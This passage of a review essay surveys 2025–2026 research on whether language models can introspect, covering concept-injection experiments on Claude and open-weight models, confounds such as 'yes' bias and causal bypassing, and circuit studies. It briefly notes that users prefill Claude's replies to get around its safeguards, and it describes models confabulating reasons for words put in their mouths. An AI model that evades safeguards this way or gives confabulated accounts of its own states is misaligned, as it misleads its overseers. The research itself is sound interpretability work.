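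This design addresses all four of Lindsey's criteria for introspection: accuracy, grounding, internality and a metacognitive representation. Lindsey chose the word, so it is easy to check whether a report is accurate. The two kinds of trial differ only in the injection, so a difference in the reports must depend on the injection. For internality, Lindsey counted a success only if the model reported an injected thought before writing the word, because once the word was written, the model could have read it in its own reply.

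Lindsey asked about detection to test the last criterion, which an urge to say "bread" alone would not satisfy. The bread pattern doesn't encode the answer "yes", so to answer yes only when a concept has been injected, the network has to register something about its own state, such as that a concept is active for no apparent reason. Lindsey regards such answers as indirect evidence of a second-order representation.

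### How often Claude noticed

Lindsey injected concepts for 50 words into nine Claude models and used another model to judge the replies. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, noticing and naming the concept in about 20% of trials at the most favourable strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. None of the nine models reported an injection in 100 control trials, so saying yes often and guessing well can't explain the 20%.

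The failures took several forms. Weak injections usually had no visible effect. Sometimes the model denied detecting anything while showing the concept's influence, as when it wrote "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Very strong injections overwhelmed the model. When the injected concept was "vegetables", it replied that fruits and vegetables were good for it. In another trial, the model denied noticing anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence about its normal mental state, and then corrected itself. Lindsey didn't count such corrections as successes because the model could have been reacting to the word it had just written.

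An injection might make a model more inclined to say yes. Lindsey tested this with unrelated questions whose answer was no, and the injections didn't make the model say yes more often. An injection might also make the model more likely to mention the injected word, and claiming to detect a thought would give it a way to do so. But Opus 4.1 still succeeded in 18% of trials when the prompt invited it to talk about any concept if it detected nothing.

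Random patterns of activation were harder to notice, leading to a report in only 9 of 100 trials even at a much higher strength. The explanation in the prompt also mattered. When Lindsey just asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies showed signs of identifying the concept. Opus 4.1 may therefore need to be told what to look for. Its replies also included details that nobody can check, such as a thought feeling "overly intense", which may be confabulated even when the rest of the report is correct.

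### Telling a thought from a text or an image

People can usually distinguish what they are reading from what they are thinking about. In a second experiment, Lindsey gave the models a sentence and injected an unrelated word into their internal states at the sentence's tokens. A model that can make this distinction should copy the sentence exactly when told to repeat it, and give the injected word when asked what word it was thinking about. Lindsey scored the second answer by having a judge match it to one of ten words, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, every model performed well above chance on both tasks, and Opus 4 and 4.1 again did best.

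Lindsey doesn't find this very surprising. Earlier layers may hold the wording of a text while later layers hold more abstract information, so the model may only need to use different attention heads for the two instructions. The result was also fragile, as the Opus models did substantially worse when the prompt no longer told them to answer immediately.

Models that take images as well as text more easily confuse their input with an injected thought. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, tested six such open-weight models. They asked each model what it saw, whether it detected an injected thought, and what the thought was. Only Gemma 3 27B could reliably identify the concepts. With a blank grey image, it reported the injected concept as a thought rather than something it saw in 35% of trials. When the researchers made the same injection but asked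 only for the first word that came to mind, it gave the concept in 3% of trials. It had three false alarms in 972 trials.

But when the image showed a different object, Gemma's success rate fell from 35% to 3%. Doubling the strength of the injection didn't make the concept easier to recognise as a thought either, and the model reported *seeing* the absent object in 51% of trials. The low rate of false alarms also depended on the wording of the prompt. With one rewording, Gemma reported an injected thought for 93% of pictures when nothing had been injected. The thoughts it reported were associations with the picture, such as "temptation" for an apple. These associations may well have been active in the network, in which case the model identified the thought correctly but was wrong that it had been injected.

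### Words put in the model's mouth

In those experiments, the researchers asked the model about its thoughts, but Lindsey also looked for a situation in which introspection would be useful to a model without such a request. Users can write the beginning of Claude's reply, and some do this to get around its safeguards, so it is useful for Claude to recognise words that aren't its own. Lindsey showed it a sentence, asked for the word that came to mind, and filled in an unrelated answer for it, such as "bread". When Lindsey then asked whether it had meant to say that, the model typically called it an accident.

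The model could have worked this out by judging from the sentence alone that "bread" was an unlikely answer, or by drawing on the activations from just before the answer, which would represent what it had been about to say. To test which it did, Lindsey injected the bread pattern into the activations on the sentence. The model then became more likely to accept "bread" as intentional, and it made up a reason for having said it. Injecting a different word, or injecting bread after the answer, did not have the same effect.

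This experiment is Lindsey's best evidence that a model uses a trace of its earlier computation to judge its own behaviour. Changing the model's earlier activations changed its judgement even though the text was the same, so the model can apparently check whether a word fits what those activations were leading up to. The reasons the model invented resemble those that people gave for choosing photographs they hadn't chosen.

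It is less clear that the activations represented an intention. The injection covered the tokens of the sentence, so it may have changed how the model represented the sentence rather than any plan to say "bread". Lindsey confirmed that the model could still copy the sentence correctly, but it might have been able to do that even if the injection made it represent the sentence as being more about bread. The effect was strongest slightly over halfway through Opus 4.1, at a different layer than in the first two experiments. This suggests that the model has several narrow mechanisms rather than one general ability to inspect itself.

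### Holding a word in mind

Lindsey's last experiment tested whether models could control their internal states. The models had to copy a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The copied sentence couldn't show whether they had followed the instruction, so Lindsey measured how closely the activations on its tokens matched the pattern for the unrelated word.

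In every model, the match was closer when the model was told to think about the word than when it was told not to. Even when told not to think about it, most models represented the word more strongly than unrelated words. Offering a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as a direct instruction. Merely mentioning it, as in "I don't often think about aquariums", had little or no comparable effect. In Opus 4.1, the pattern faded to its normal level by the final layer, so the word had essentially no influence on the output. In the older Claude 3 models, the pattern was still present at that layer.

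In Nelson and Narens's terms, this could be control without monitoring. The instruction may just cause some attention heads to copy more information from the word "aquariums" to later tokens, which doesn't require the model to track whether the copying works. Someone who abandons a failing method has to notice the failure and switch methods because of it. Lindsey's experiments test these two steps separately.

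### Evidence that the answer leaves out

In Lindsey's first experiment, the injection was still active while the model replied. *Latent Introspection* used a stricter test on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model with 64 layers. The researchers injected a concept only while the model processed a conversation's first exchange, whose text they had fixed in advance. They then switched the injection off and asked about it, so the only trace was in the key-value cache. They measured the probability that the model assigned to "yes" as its next word, rather than collecting written replies.

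With a plain prompt, this probability was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The researchers then added a document that explained how a transformer can use its earlier states, including Janus's argument about the many routes that information can take. It also contained the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability rose to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

However, falsely telling the model that someone had retrained its weights worked about as well as telling it the truth. The most accurate of the 24 prompts combined meaningless filler text with a vague question about whether some concept seemed particularly salient. It reached 84% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A model can answer that question just because a concept *is* salient, without noticing that anything is wrong. With the informative document, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy instead fell from 75.2% to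 37.9%.

The researchers also used a technique called the logit lens, which converts the activations at intermediate layers directly into word probabilities. In Qwen, the "yes" signal appeared around layer 48, peaked around layers 58 to 62 and dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Evidence of the injection was therefore present inside the network but usually missing from its answer.

Qwen's internal states also held information about the concept. With a numbered list of nine concepts and the most favourable prompt, the readout at layer 62 picked out "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread". In a shorter account of their work, vgel, Vaněk and colleagues report that Qwen couldn't name the concepts without a list and tended to guess generic words, such as "apple". The researchers acknowledge that the successful readouts show only that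 the concept was still in the network, not that the network had recognised it as an intrusion.

### A failure and a test without meanings

An independent researcher tried to repeat Lindsey's first experiment on Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open-weight models, and got no successes in 400 trials with an injection and no false alarms in 80 trials without one. The injected concepts were love and text in capital letters, which had both worked on Claude. The model wrote normally and didn't mention the concept when the injection was weak, but when it was strong, the model named the concept and wrote nonsense.

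The researcher ran 20 trials at each setting. If Llama had matched Claude's 20% success rate at any one setting, the chance of seeing no successes there would have been only about 1%, but a rate of 5% could easily have gone unnoticed. The researcher also used a compressed version of the model, which may have made its activations less robust. *Latent Introspection* cites other work that found a raised "yes" signal in this model's intermediate layers that was then suppressed in the late ones, so Llama may detect injections without reporting them. Gemma 3 27B does report them with a fifteenth as many parameters, so size alone evidently isn't enough.

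The kind of state probably matters too. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found that language models did not report pain states that researchers had injected.

An injected concept has a meaning, which may influence the model's answer. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, avoided this problem by using disturbances without meaning. They either set a random selection of a network's activations to zero (dropout) or added random numbers to the activations. They did this to one of two sentences in a prompt and asked the model which sentence had been disturbed. At suitable strengths, all eight open-weight models were right at least about 80% of the time, and most reached 100%. The models could still answer simple questions about the other sentence, such as which sentence was about animals, so they weren't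 just choosing the disturbed sentence regardless of the question.

Most of the models could also detect whether a single sentence had a disturbance. They wrongly reported one in at most 12.6% of undisturbed sentences, and reported one more often as the disturbance grew stronger. Identifying the type of disturbance was much harder. Only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B got steadily better at telling dropout from noise as both became stronger. The pattern held when the researchers called the two options "masking" and "jitter", but not for any of 50 pairs of unrelated labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate". Fornasiere and colleagues can't explain how a model connects the word "dropout", which it learned from its training text, with the effect of dropout on its own activations.

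A search found no concept-injection tests on frontier models released since mid-2026. Lindsey's figure of 20% describes models from 2025 that Anthropic has since replaced. Newer models may not do better, because although the two most capable models Lindsey tested scored highest, capability didn't strongly predict performance among the others.

### What detects the disturbance

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces how Gemma 3 27B notices an injection. The researchers injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62 and scored noticing separately from naming. Naming is easier to explain, because adding the bread pattern to a late layer makes the word "bread" more likely whether or not the model notices the injection. Gemma noticed about 39% of injections by itself, but when the researchers wrote "Yes, I detect an injected thought" into its reply, it named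 the concept about 58% of the time.

Models built on Mamba, a recurrent design, can also name concepts with this help. In *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), the injected concept was one model's top choice for the next word in 49 of 101 cases and another model's in 93 of 99. Because the researchers had supplied the "yes", these figures don't show whether either model would have noticed anything.

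Macar and colleagues found that the model notices an injection through a mechanism with two stages. The first consists of a very large number of features just after the injection, called evidence carriers. Each becomes more active as the injection pushes the activations further in a particular direction. Some relate to the injected concept, such as a feature for geological terms when the concept is granite, while others respond to things like interjections. The second stage consists of features called gates, in the MLP layers from about layer 45 onward, which push the answer towards "no". The gates are most active when there is no injection, so "no" is the default answer. When there is an injection, the evidence carriers together reduce the gates' activity, and the model can then answer "yes".

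The researchers tested this by changing the features directly. When they reset the top gates to their activity in a trial without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' reduced activity into a trial with no injection, the model reported an injected thought up to 25% of the time. Removing the evidence carriers for the most important gate roughly doubled its activity. Changing the features that most strongly pushed the answer towards "yes" made no difference to detection. The model seems to detect an injection mainly because the injection suppresses the gates, which otherwise push the answer towards "no".

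Resetting the gates had a much smaller effect on naming, which fell from 57.7% to 46.2%. The mechanism therefore mostly detects that something is unusual, largely regardless of what it is.

### What carries the report across tokens

A model could also report where an injection took place. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave three small open-weight models a text with ten labelled tokens. They injected a concept at one of the tokens or at none, and the model had to answer with that token's label or "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't use its own reply as evidence and no other model had to judge the answer.

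| Model | Right position, with an injection | Correct "none", without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten positions would give 10%. These rates would be lower for arbitrary concepts, because the researchers kept the 300 that each model had located best in a preliminary test. But random patterns of the same size did not work, and neither did writing the concept's name in the text without an injection.

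The injection happens at one token and the report at a later one, so attention has to carry the information between them. Zou and colleagues found that 32 heads in each model's middle layers, about 3% to 4% of the total, affect whether the model reports a position at all. They call these gate heads. One or two heads in a later layer, which they call router heads, affect which position the model reports.

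The researchers separated the two roles by combining outputs from different trials. For example, the gate heads' outputs might come from a trial with an injection at position 3, and the router heads' outputs from a trial with an injection at position 7. The model answered 7 in 38% to 40% of such trials and 3 in 3% to 5%. In another test, they gave the gate heads the outputs they would normally have without an injection. This suppressed reports even when the router heads still had the position.

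The gate heads can block a report like Gemma's gates do, but they are a different part of the network. Macar and colleagues found that no single attention head or attention layer was critical to noticing the injection. This is probably because the injection was still active at the token where the answer began, so nothing had to carry the information there. In both studies, the network could have the relevant information and still fail to report it.

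Zou and colleagues also compared concepts that the models located well with concepts they located badly. The injections of the well-located concepts were only slightly larger, measured inside the gate heads, but they were a considerably better match for what the heads respond to. A model can therefore fail to report a strong disturbance if its gate heads are not sensitive to it.

### What post-training changes

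Base models, which are trained only to predict text, do poorly on Lindsey's task and often report injections that never happened. The base version of Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in about 40% of trials both when there was one and when there wasn't.

After this initial training, developers usually train a model to imitate example answers. Many then use preference training, which makes the better of two answers more likely relative to the worse one. Macar and colleagues tested published versions of OLMo 3.1 32B from each stage and found that its reports became informative only after preference training. They then took the version from just before preference training and trained it in different ways.

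| Further training | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 points |
| Imitating the better answers | −13.5 points |
| Preference pairs | +14.4 points |
| Preference pairs, shuffled | +0.6 points |
| Preference pairs, reversed | −21.8 points |

The effect seems to depend on the comparison between better and worse answers. No particular subject was responsible, because the effect remained when the researchers left out any one subject, and pairs from any single subject produced some of it.

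Fornasiere and colleagues got a different result with OLMo. Its base version was already better than chance at telling which of two sentences they had disturbed. But when they asked whether a single sentence had been disturbed, it too answered at chance. Perhaps initial training gives the network a signal that something is unusual, and preference training connects that signal to a yes-or-no answer. But noise and concepts may produce different signals, so the two studies may have tested different abilities. Preference training also made OLMo more likely to answer no to any question without a clear answer, such as whether a coin had landed heads. A model that answers no by default will have fewer false alarms, which makes its yeses more informative.

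Post-training can also make a model less likely to report changes it detects. Macar and colleagues removed the activation pattern that makes Gemma refuse requests. At a weaker injection strength than in their main experiments, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the share of trials in which the model both detected the injection and named the concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. False alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. The gates worked much as before in this version, so they aren't simply part of the refusal mechanism. Training a small addition to the network raised detection even more and caused no false alarms on new concepts.

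## Could models pass the introspection tests without introspecting?

In concept injection, an experimenter disturbs a network and then asks it about the disturbance, so a correct report might just be a side effect of the disturbance. Similarly, suppose an experimenter shakes a woman's chair hard enough to make her head bob, then asks whether the chair is shaking. The bobbing looks like a nod, which would be the correct answer, but she may not be answering the question.

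### A general push towards "yes"

The obvious check is to shake the chair again and ask whether the Earth is flat. Lindsey did the equivalent with Claude, and the injections didn't make it say yes to unrelated questions more often. But counting answers can miss a push in that direction. Before a network selects a token, it gives every possible token a score, called a logit. The difference between two logits sets the odds between the two tokens:

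logit("yes") − logit("no") = log(probability of "yes" / probability of "no")

If the difference is −10, the probability of "yes" is about 0.005%. Raising the difference to −5 by an injection is a large shift, but the probability is still only 0.7%, so a researcher who counts answers will see no change. The same shift could change the answer from "no" to "yes" on a question where the model was initially less certain.

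Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, directly compared the logits for "yes" and "no" in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model with 32 layers. They injected a concept into the tokens of one sentence and asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought there. Then they repeated the injections but asked questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The table gives the average change in the difference between the two logits.

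| Layer of the injection | Change on the detection question | Change on factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.65 | +1.66 |
| 4 | +0.49 | +0.50 |
| 8 | −0.13 | −0.12 |
| 16 | −0.38 | −0.37 |
| 30 | −0.41 | −0.39 |

Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the injections' effects on the detection question and on questions about breathing underwater had a correlation of 0.999. The injections had no effect specific to the detection question.

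Without the factual questions, the same data would have looked impressive. The strongest injections at layer 0 gave an accuracy of 97.3%, because the scoring counted any shift towards "yes" as a detection, even if the model still preferred "no", as it usually does. With these injections, the average difference rose only from −3.96 to about −0.77, which still favours "no" by about two to one.

Other models behave less uniformly. An independent researcher made a similar comparison on 14 open-weight models and subtracted the change on factual questions from the change on the detection question. The average difference was +0.013, which is indistinguishable from zero, but it was +4.14 for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and −2.83 for one with 32 billion.

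The researcher's explanation is that an injection makes a model less sure of whatever it would otherwise have answered. Answers that started as a strong "no" moved towards "yes", and answers that started as a strong "yes", such as to whether the Earth is round, tended to move towards "no". Models usually start with a strong "no" when asked about injected thoughts, so a loss of confidence would look as if they were starting to detect one.

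The best reply comes from tests that a model can't pass just by being pushed towards answering "yes". In *Latent Introspection*, the researchers tried to recover which of nine concepts they had injected earlier in the conversation. Identifying one of nine equally likely concepts takes about 3.17 bits of information. The recovered concepts carried 0.61 bits about the injected ones, and 1.05 bits when the prompt explained how a model could introspect. A general push towards "yes" contains no information about whether the concept was bread or death. However, a concept can also persist in the network without the model recognising it.

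Hahami and colleagues also asked Llama questions that didn't have a yes-or-no answer. When they injected a concept into two sentences at different strengths, the model picked the sentence with the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When they injected a concept into one of ten sentences, the model identified the right one up to 88% of the time. They swapped the strengths and moved the injection through all ten positions, so a bias toward a particular sentence number couldn't explain the results.

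This worked only for injections in the early layers. Just after an injection at layer 2, every attention head in the next layer increased its attention to the altered sentence more than to any other. But the correct answer emerged gradually over many more layers, and meanwhile the network weakened the disturbance. An injection near the final layer left too few layers to turn the disturbance into an answer. So the same small model that showed no sign of detection on the yes-or-no question could compute where an injection was. Failing that question therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the information.

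### Noticing a disturbance without knowing what it is

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's first experiment with 821 concepts on two much larger open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They propose that these models detect that something unusual has happened but not what it is.

Qwen reported an injection in up to 53.9% of trials, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. The figures for Llama were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model reported an injection in the control trials, but there were only 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama. The rates leave out incoherent replies, which strong injections often produced.

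The researchers tested for a push towards "yes" by asking Qwen whether *another* model had received an injection. At many layers, it said yes as often as it did about itself, which they attribute to a bias that the prompt creates. At other layers, it said yes more often about itself, and they based most of their later tests on those. Even there, Qwen sometimes agreed with absurd claims. With one strong injection at layer 30, it agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It still reported its own injections more often than it agreed with either claim.

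Results from the middle layers support the same conclusion. Even when the models denied an injection, the odds of "yes" over "no" in these layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than when there was no injection. On plain factual questions, the injections lowered those odds, whereas a general push towards "yes" would have raised them.

The wrong guesses are the main evidence about what the models detected. "Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. If a model could partly identify an injected concept, you would expect near misses instead, such as "river" for "ocean". Qwen seems to treat "apple" as a standard example of a word, since it gave "apple" a 97% probability when just asked to name a word. Even without the "apple" guesses, Qwen's wrong guesses were more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts.

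Lederman and Mahowald then tried to affect naming and detection separately. They replaced the model's short acknowledgement before the question, normally "Ok.", with the concept, such as "Bread." This raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points but its detection rate by at most 11.4, with no false alarms. When they stopped the injection before the reply, detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned concepts injected at later layers much less often.

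The timing of the guesses also supports this. Wrong guesses typically appeared about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones appeared after about 43 words on average for injections at layer 35. The model seems to decide first that there is a thought, then guess "apple" unless the continuing injection pushes it towards the right word.

Lederman and Mahowald still count this as introspection. They compare it to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people can have a real reaction and then make up an explanation for it. On their view, the detection is genuine but the apple is confabulated. The independent researcher who tested 14 models found something similar. Each question named a concept, and the researcher injected either that concept or an unrelated one. No model said yes significantly more often when the two matched. The researcher took this as evidence against introspection, because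 a model that represents its own state should represent which state it is in.

This is partly a disagreement about how much introspection requires. The multiplying student suspected 1,100 was wrong before she knew why, and most people would say she had learned something about how her work was going. But suspicion alone only gives a thinker reason to stop and check. Choosing a better method also requires some idea of what went wrong, which these models made up.

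"Content-agnostic" may also be too strong a description of the mechanism. In the circuit studies of Gemma and other models, some concepts triggered the mechanism much more easily than others. So the content of an injection can affect whether a model notices it, even if the model can't report that content.

### Reports that bypass the state

An accurate report can depend on an experimenter's intervention without depending on the state that the intervention produced. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, gave this problem its name. Researchers hope to find a single chain:

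intervention → internal state → report

In causal bypassing, two separate arrows leave the intervention:

intervention → internal state

intervention → report

The report is correct in both cases, and it appears only when the experimenter intervenes. But in the second case, removing the state would not change the report.

Suppose a model trained on examples of risky choices describes itself as a risk-taker. The training may have given it a tendency to take risks and, separately, taught it the fact "I take risks". In that case, the model would still call itself a risk-taker if the tendency disappeared. Similarly, a hint in a prompt can change a model's answer and lead the model to mention the hint, without the change causing the mention. Injecting "bread" can make a model say it is thinking about bread simply because the injection makes the word more likely.

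Reports about strategies have the same weakness. Morris and Plunkett give the example of a person who has read *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Daniel Kahneman's book about mental shortcuts, and correctly guesses that she is using one of them because people generally do. She hasn't observed her method, so her report would be of little use if she did something unusual. The distinction matters in practice because stored facts about oneself can go out of date, while a report that depends on one's current state changes when that state does.

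Morris and Plunkett originally thought that Lindsey's detection question was the only test that effectively ruled out a bypass, because a pattern for "bread" doesn't encode the answer "yes".

In a comment on Morris and Plunkett's post, Shiller suggested how a model could pass without introspecting. In the example, a playwright will win $1,000 for working the word "aardvark" naturally into a play. The playwright writes a scene in which a scientist stimulates a patient's brain and asks whether the patient feels anything. The patient says yes and describes an aardvark. The playwright chose "yes" only to make room for the aardvark, and nobody has observed anything. Injecting the concept of bread might similarly incline a model to mention bread, and it could do so naturally by claiming to detect a thought about bread.

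To address this objection, Lindsey ran the test in which Claude was invited to talk about any concept if it detected nothing. Shiller accepted the result as decent but not conclusive evidence.

Qwen's "apple" answers also count against the playwright explanation, at least for that model. If the "yes" served to create an opening to discuss bread, Qwen should have named bread. The test with matching and unrelated concepts is further evidence against the explanation, because a model creating such an opening should have said "yes" more readily when the question was about bread. Both results make it more likely that the "yes" came from something general, such as lost confidence or a sense that something was unusual, but neither shows that the models introspected.

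According to Morris and Plunkett, the underlying difficulty is that interventions are imprecise. If researchers could change one internal state and be sure that any other changes resulted from it, a changed report would settle the question. But adding a large pattern to the residual stream may change other states directly, so researchers have to judge whether a bypass is plausible.

### Can a model label its own activations?

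Singh and colleagues hold that introspection in the strong sense requires privileged access and second-order computation (the report must come from a second-order representation). They examined two kinds of experiment and concluded that one fails to establish even privileged access, while the other does not test for second-order computation.

The experiment that fails to establish privileged access is in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, by Li Ji-An and colleagues. It is based on biofeedback, in which people watch a readout of their own heart rate or brain activity and learn to control it. The researchers ran sentences through a model, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", and measured where each sentence's activations fell along a chosen direction. They labelled each sentence by whether its value was high or low. Then they put labelled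 sentences in a prompt and asked the model to label a new one. The model did considerably better than chance.

The labels come from the model's activations, but they can still be predictable from the words, so correct labels don't show that the model was reading its activations. In one version, the researchers chose a direction that separated ethical actions from unethical ones. A model that worked out that the labels tracked ethics could label new sentences by judging the actions they described.

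To test this, Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before finding the direction. The new direction had nothing to do with ethics, but every sentence still had a position along it. A model that could read its own activations could in principle have learned to report that position. Accuracy fell almost to the level a model would reach by always giving the more common label.

In the other version, Ji-An and colleagues used the directions along which activations varied most from sentence to sentence. For this version, Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the network's initial representations of the words, before any layer had put them in context. With the same number of examples, these classifiers did as well as the model or better. Singh and colleagues got similar results with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters.

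Ji-An and colleagues also asked models to push their activations towards one label or the other, and the models had some success. The same objection applies, because a model can write a more ethical sentence without controlling its activations in any special way.

A second study, by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, has a similar problem. It tested whether a model could report how strongly it believed a fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, when the prompt claimed the capital was Rome. The researchers sorted the belief strengths into three groups, and the model had to predict the group from examples. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time about its original belief and 54% of the time about the competing one. Classifiers that saw only the words "France" and "Rome", with no sign of a conflict, reached 50% and 55%. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers relied on something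 as simple as how common the words are.

The controls show that the original successes are no evidence of privileged access. They don't show that the model ignored its activations, because equal accuracy can't establish that, as in Nisbett and Bellows's comparison with strangers. The shuffled labels are also a demanding test, since the network may not use an arbitrary direction in its activations, and nobody expects a person to report the average activity of a random set of neurons.

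### Tampering from inside and from outside

Concept injection satisfies the privileged-access condition, because the text is the same with and without an injection. Singh and colleagues instead question what the model's reports are about. In Lindsey's design, every trial was either normal or had an injection, so "someone has changed my activations" and "something is unusual" were true in exactly the same trials. A model could therefore answer correctly by detecting only that something was unusual.

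They added a third kind of trial, called gaslighting, in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept and that everything it wants to say relates to that concept. This makes the situation odd and pushes the model towards the concept without anyone changing its activations directly.

When the only possible answers were an injected thought or nothing, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B did well on the original task. Both had few false alarms, and Llama detected injections more often than Claude had. But both also reported an injected thought in gaslighting trials. That mistake is partly excusable, because the prompt had interfered with them and they had no other way to report that.

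The researchers therefore added a third possible answer, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama's performance dropped to nearly chance, and it chose the injected thought disproportionately often. Qwen3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B, which largely reproduced Lindsey's results with two answers, also failed with three. Singh and colleagues conclude that models may succeed on the original task because they are sensitive to irregularity in general. They do not conclude that these models cannot introspect.

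A person can know their mental state and be wrong about where it came from. A man with a tune in his head may not know whether he remembered it or just heard it on a radio next door, but he knows there is a tune. Singh and colleagues accept this, and also that passing the three-way test wouldn't prove introspection, because a model could learn the signature of an injection without representing the injection as something that had happened to its own thinking. They imagine a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the total size of its activations exceeds a threshold. Such a program could be very reliable, but it wouldn't be monitoring its thoughts.

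A general alarm fits the results from open-weight models that noticed injections and guessed "apple" much better than it fits Lindsey's experiment with words put into Claude's reply. In that experiment, injecting "bread" beforehand made Claude more willing to accept the word "bread" as its own, but injecting an unrelated word didn't. If Claude had only an alarm for anything unusual, both injections should have set it off. Something in the network must have compared the word with the content of the earlier activations, although that comparison might be ordinary processing of what fits the context rather than a second-order representation.

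Singh and colleagues couldn't run their three-way test on the Claude models that Lindsey studied, because nobody outside Anthropic can inject anything into them.

### Information that is there before a model can report it

Asking a model which sentence received an injection avoids the bias towards answering "yes", and the model can't identify the sentence from a general signal that something is wrong without some information about location. This question has therefore become one of the more convincing tests. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (November 2026), Rubin, Timmel and colleagues examined how much a model must be able to do to pass it.

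In one experiment, versions of OLMo 3 32B were given nine numbered sentences, one of which had a pattern injected into it, and asked which one it was. A linear probe was also trained to identify the sentence from the activations at the point where the model would answer. The probe measures whether the information is easy to recover, which is separate from whether the model can report it in its answer.

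Early in training, after 8.4 billion tokens, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model was right 11.1% of the time, the rate expected from guessing among nine sentences. By the end of the base model's training, the probe had reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%. So the network contained the information almost from the start but learned to report it much later, without the preference training that seems to matter for yes-or-no detection.

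Even in an untrained network with random weights, the probe found the right sentence 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% when the researchers shuffled the labels. In a further test, they left out the question and all mention of an alteration, injected strong random patterns into untrained networks, and read the activations at later tokens that had received no injection. The probe was right 31.5% of the time just after the list and 21.5% after another 256 tokens, compared with about 11% when there was no injection.

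A disturbance at one token spreads to later ones even in an untrained network, which nobody would say introspects, because attention copies information forward whatever the weights are. A model that learns to name the altered sentence may therefore have learned only to read a trace that the architecture makes easy to extract. Its answer is still a real report about an internal event, and it relies on the model's privileged access, since the text contains no clue. But this gives little reason to expect the same model to explain how it solved a problem, because the relevant information may be much harder to extract.

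The injections were also large. In the main comparison, the added pattern was four times the size of a typical activation at the first layer, where it was injected. Moving an injection of the same relative strength to layer 6 cut the finished model's accuracy from 89.6% to 37.7%. Rubin and colleagues chose their main setting after seeing the results for many others, and they picked the one where the model's own answers were best. The probe had 288 labelled examples for each round of training, whereas the model had none in its prompt, so the early gap between them could partly reflect that the model didn't yet understand the question.

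The probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the same information when it answers, either. A network can contain information that plays no part in its output, as with the textbook values in the small networks that converted numbers between bases.

### Where the burden of proof lies

In a December 2026 review of the first year of concept-injection research, Shiller tested how much of the results could be explained without introspection. Shiller concludes that complicating factors can explain much of what looks like metacognitive access in open-weight models and generally weaken the case for introspection, though definitive conclusions are not yet possible.

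Some of those factors may hide an ability to introspect rather than imitate one. Shiller examines how a model's idea of itself as an AI leads it to deny having mental states. A model that has learned to say it has no thoughts may answer "no" to a question about injected thoughts, regardless of what its activations contain. A low detection rate is therefore hard to interpret, as is a high rate when other factors push the model towards "yes".

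Shiller's conclusion assumes that current training is unlikely to produce introspection, so claims of introspection need strong evidence. There is good reason to think this. Models spend most of their training predicting text that people wrote, and a good model of people is more useful for this than a good model of oneself. Later training rewards helpful or correct answers, which a model can often produce by checking its own earlier text. However, a network might benefit from detecting that its processing has become unusual, because it could then draw on different information. Someone who finds that more plausible will need less evidence than Shiller does, but only to accept that models can detect unusual processing, not that they can give a detailed account of their own thinking.

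The most promising candidates for introspection are the large models that outsiders can't alter. Shiller argues that the results from open-weight models put the burden on researchers with special access to show that their own models are different. These researchers already have most of the tests they would need. Anthropic could compare Claude's logits on detection questions and factual questions, ask Claude about injections into another model, and offer it the choice between an altered prompt and altered activations.

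## Which of its internal states can a model put into words?

A probe can recover information from a network's activations that the model cannot report, so something must separate the reportable states from the rest. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for that difference in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). They searched Claude models for internal states that make a particular word more likely at some point, whether or not the model ever says it, and then tested what else those states do.

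The idea comes from global workspace theory, an account of conscious access in people that Bernard Baars first proposed. It holds that many specialised brain processes run in parallel without our awareness, and that information becomes available for speech, reasoning and deliberate action when it enters a small shared workspace that the other processes can draw on. Gurnee and colleagues ask only whether a language model contains anything that works like such a workspace, and take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

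### How the Jacobian lens works

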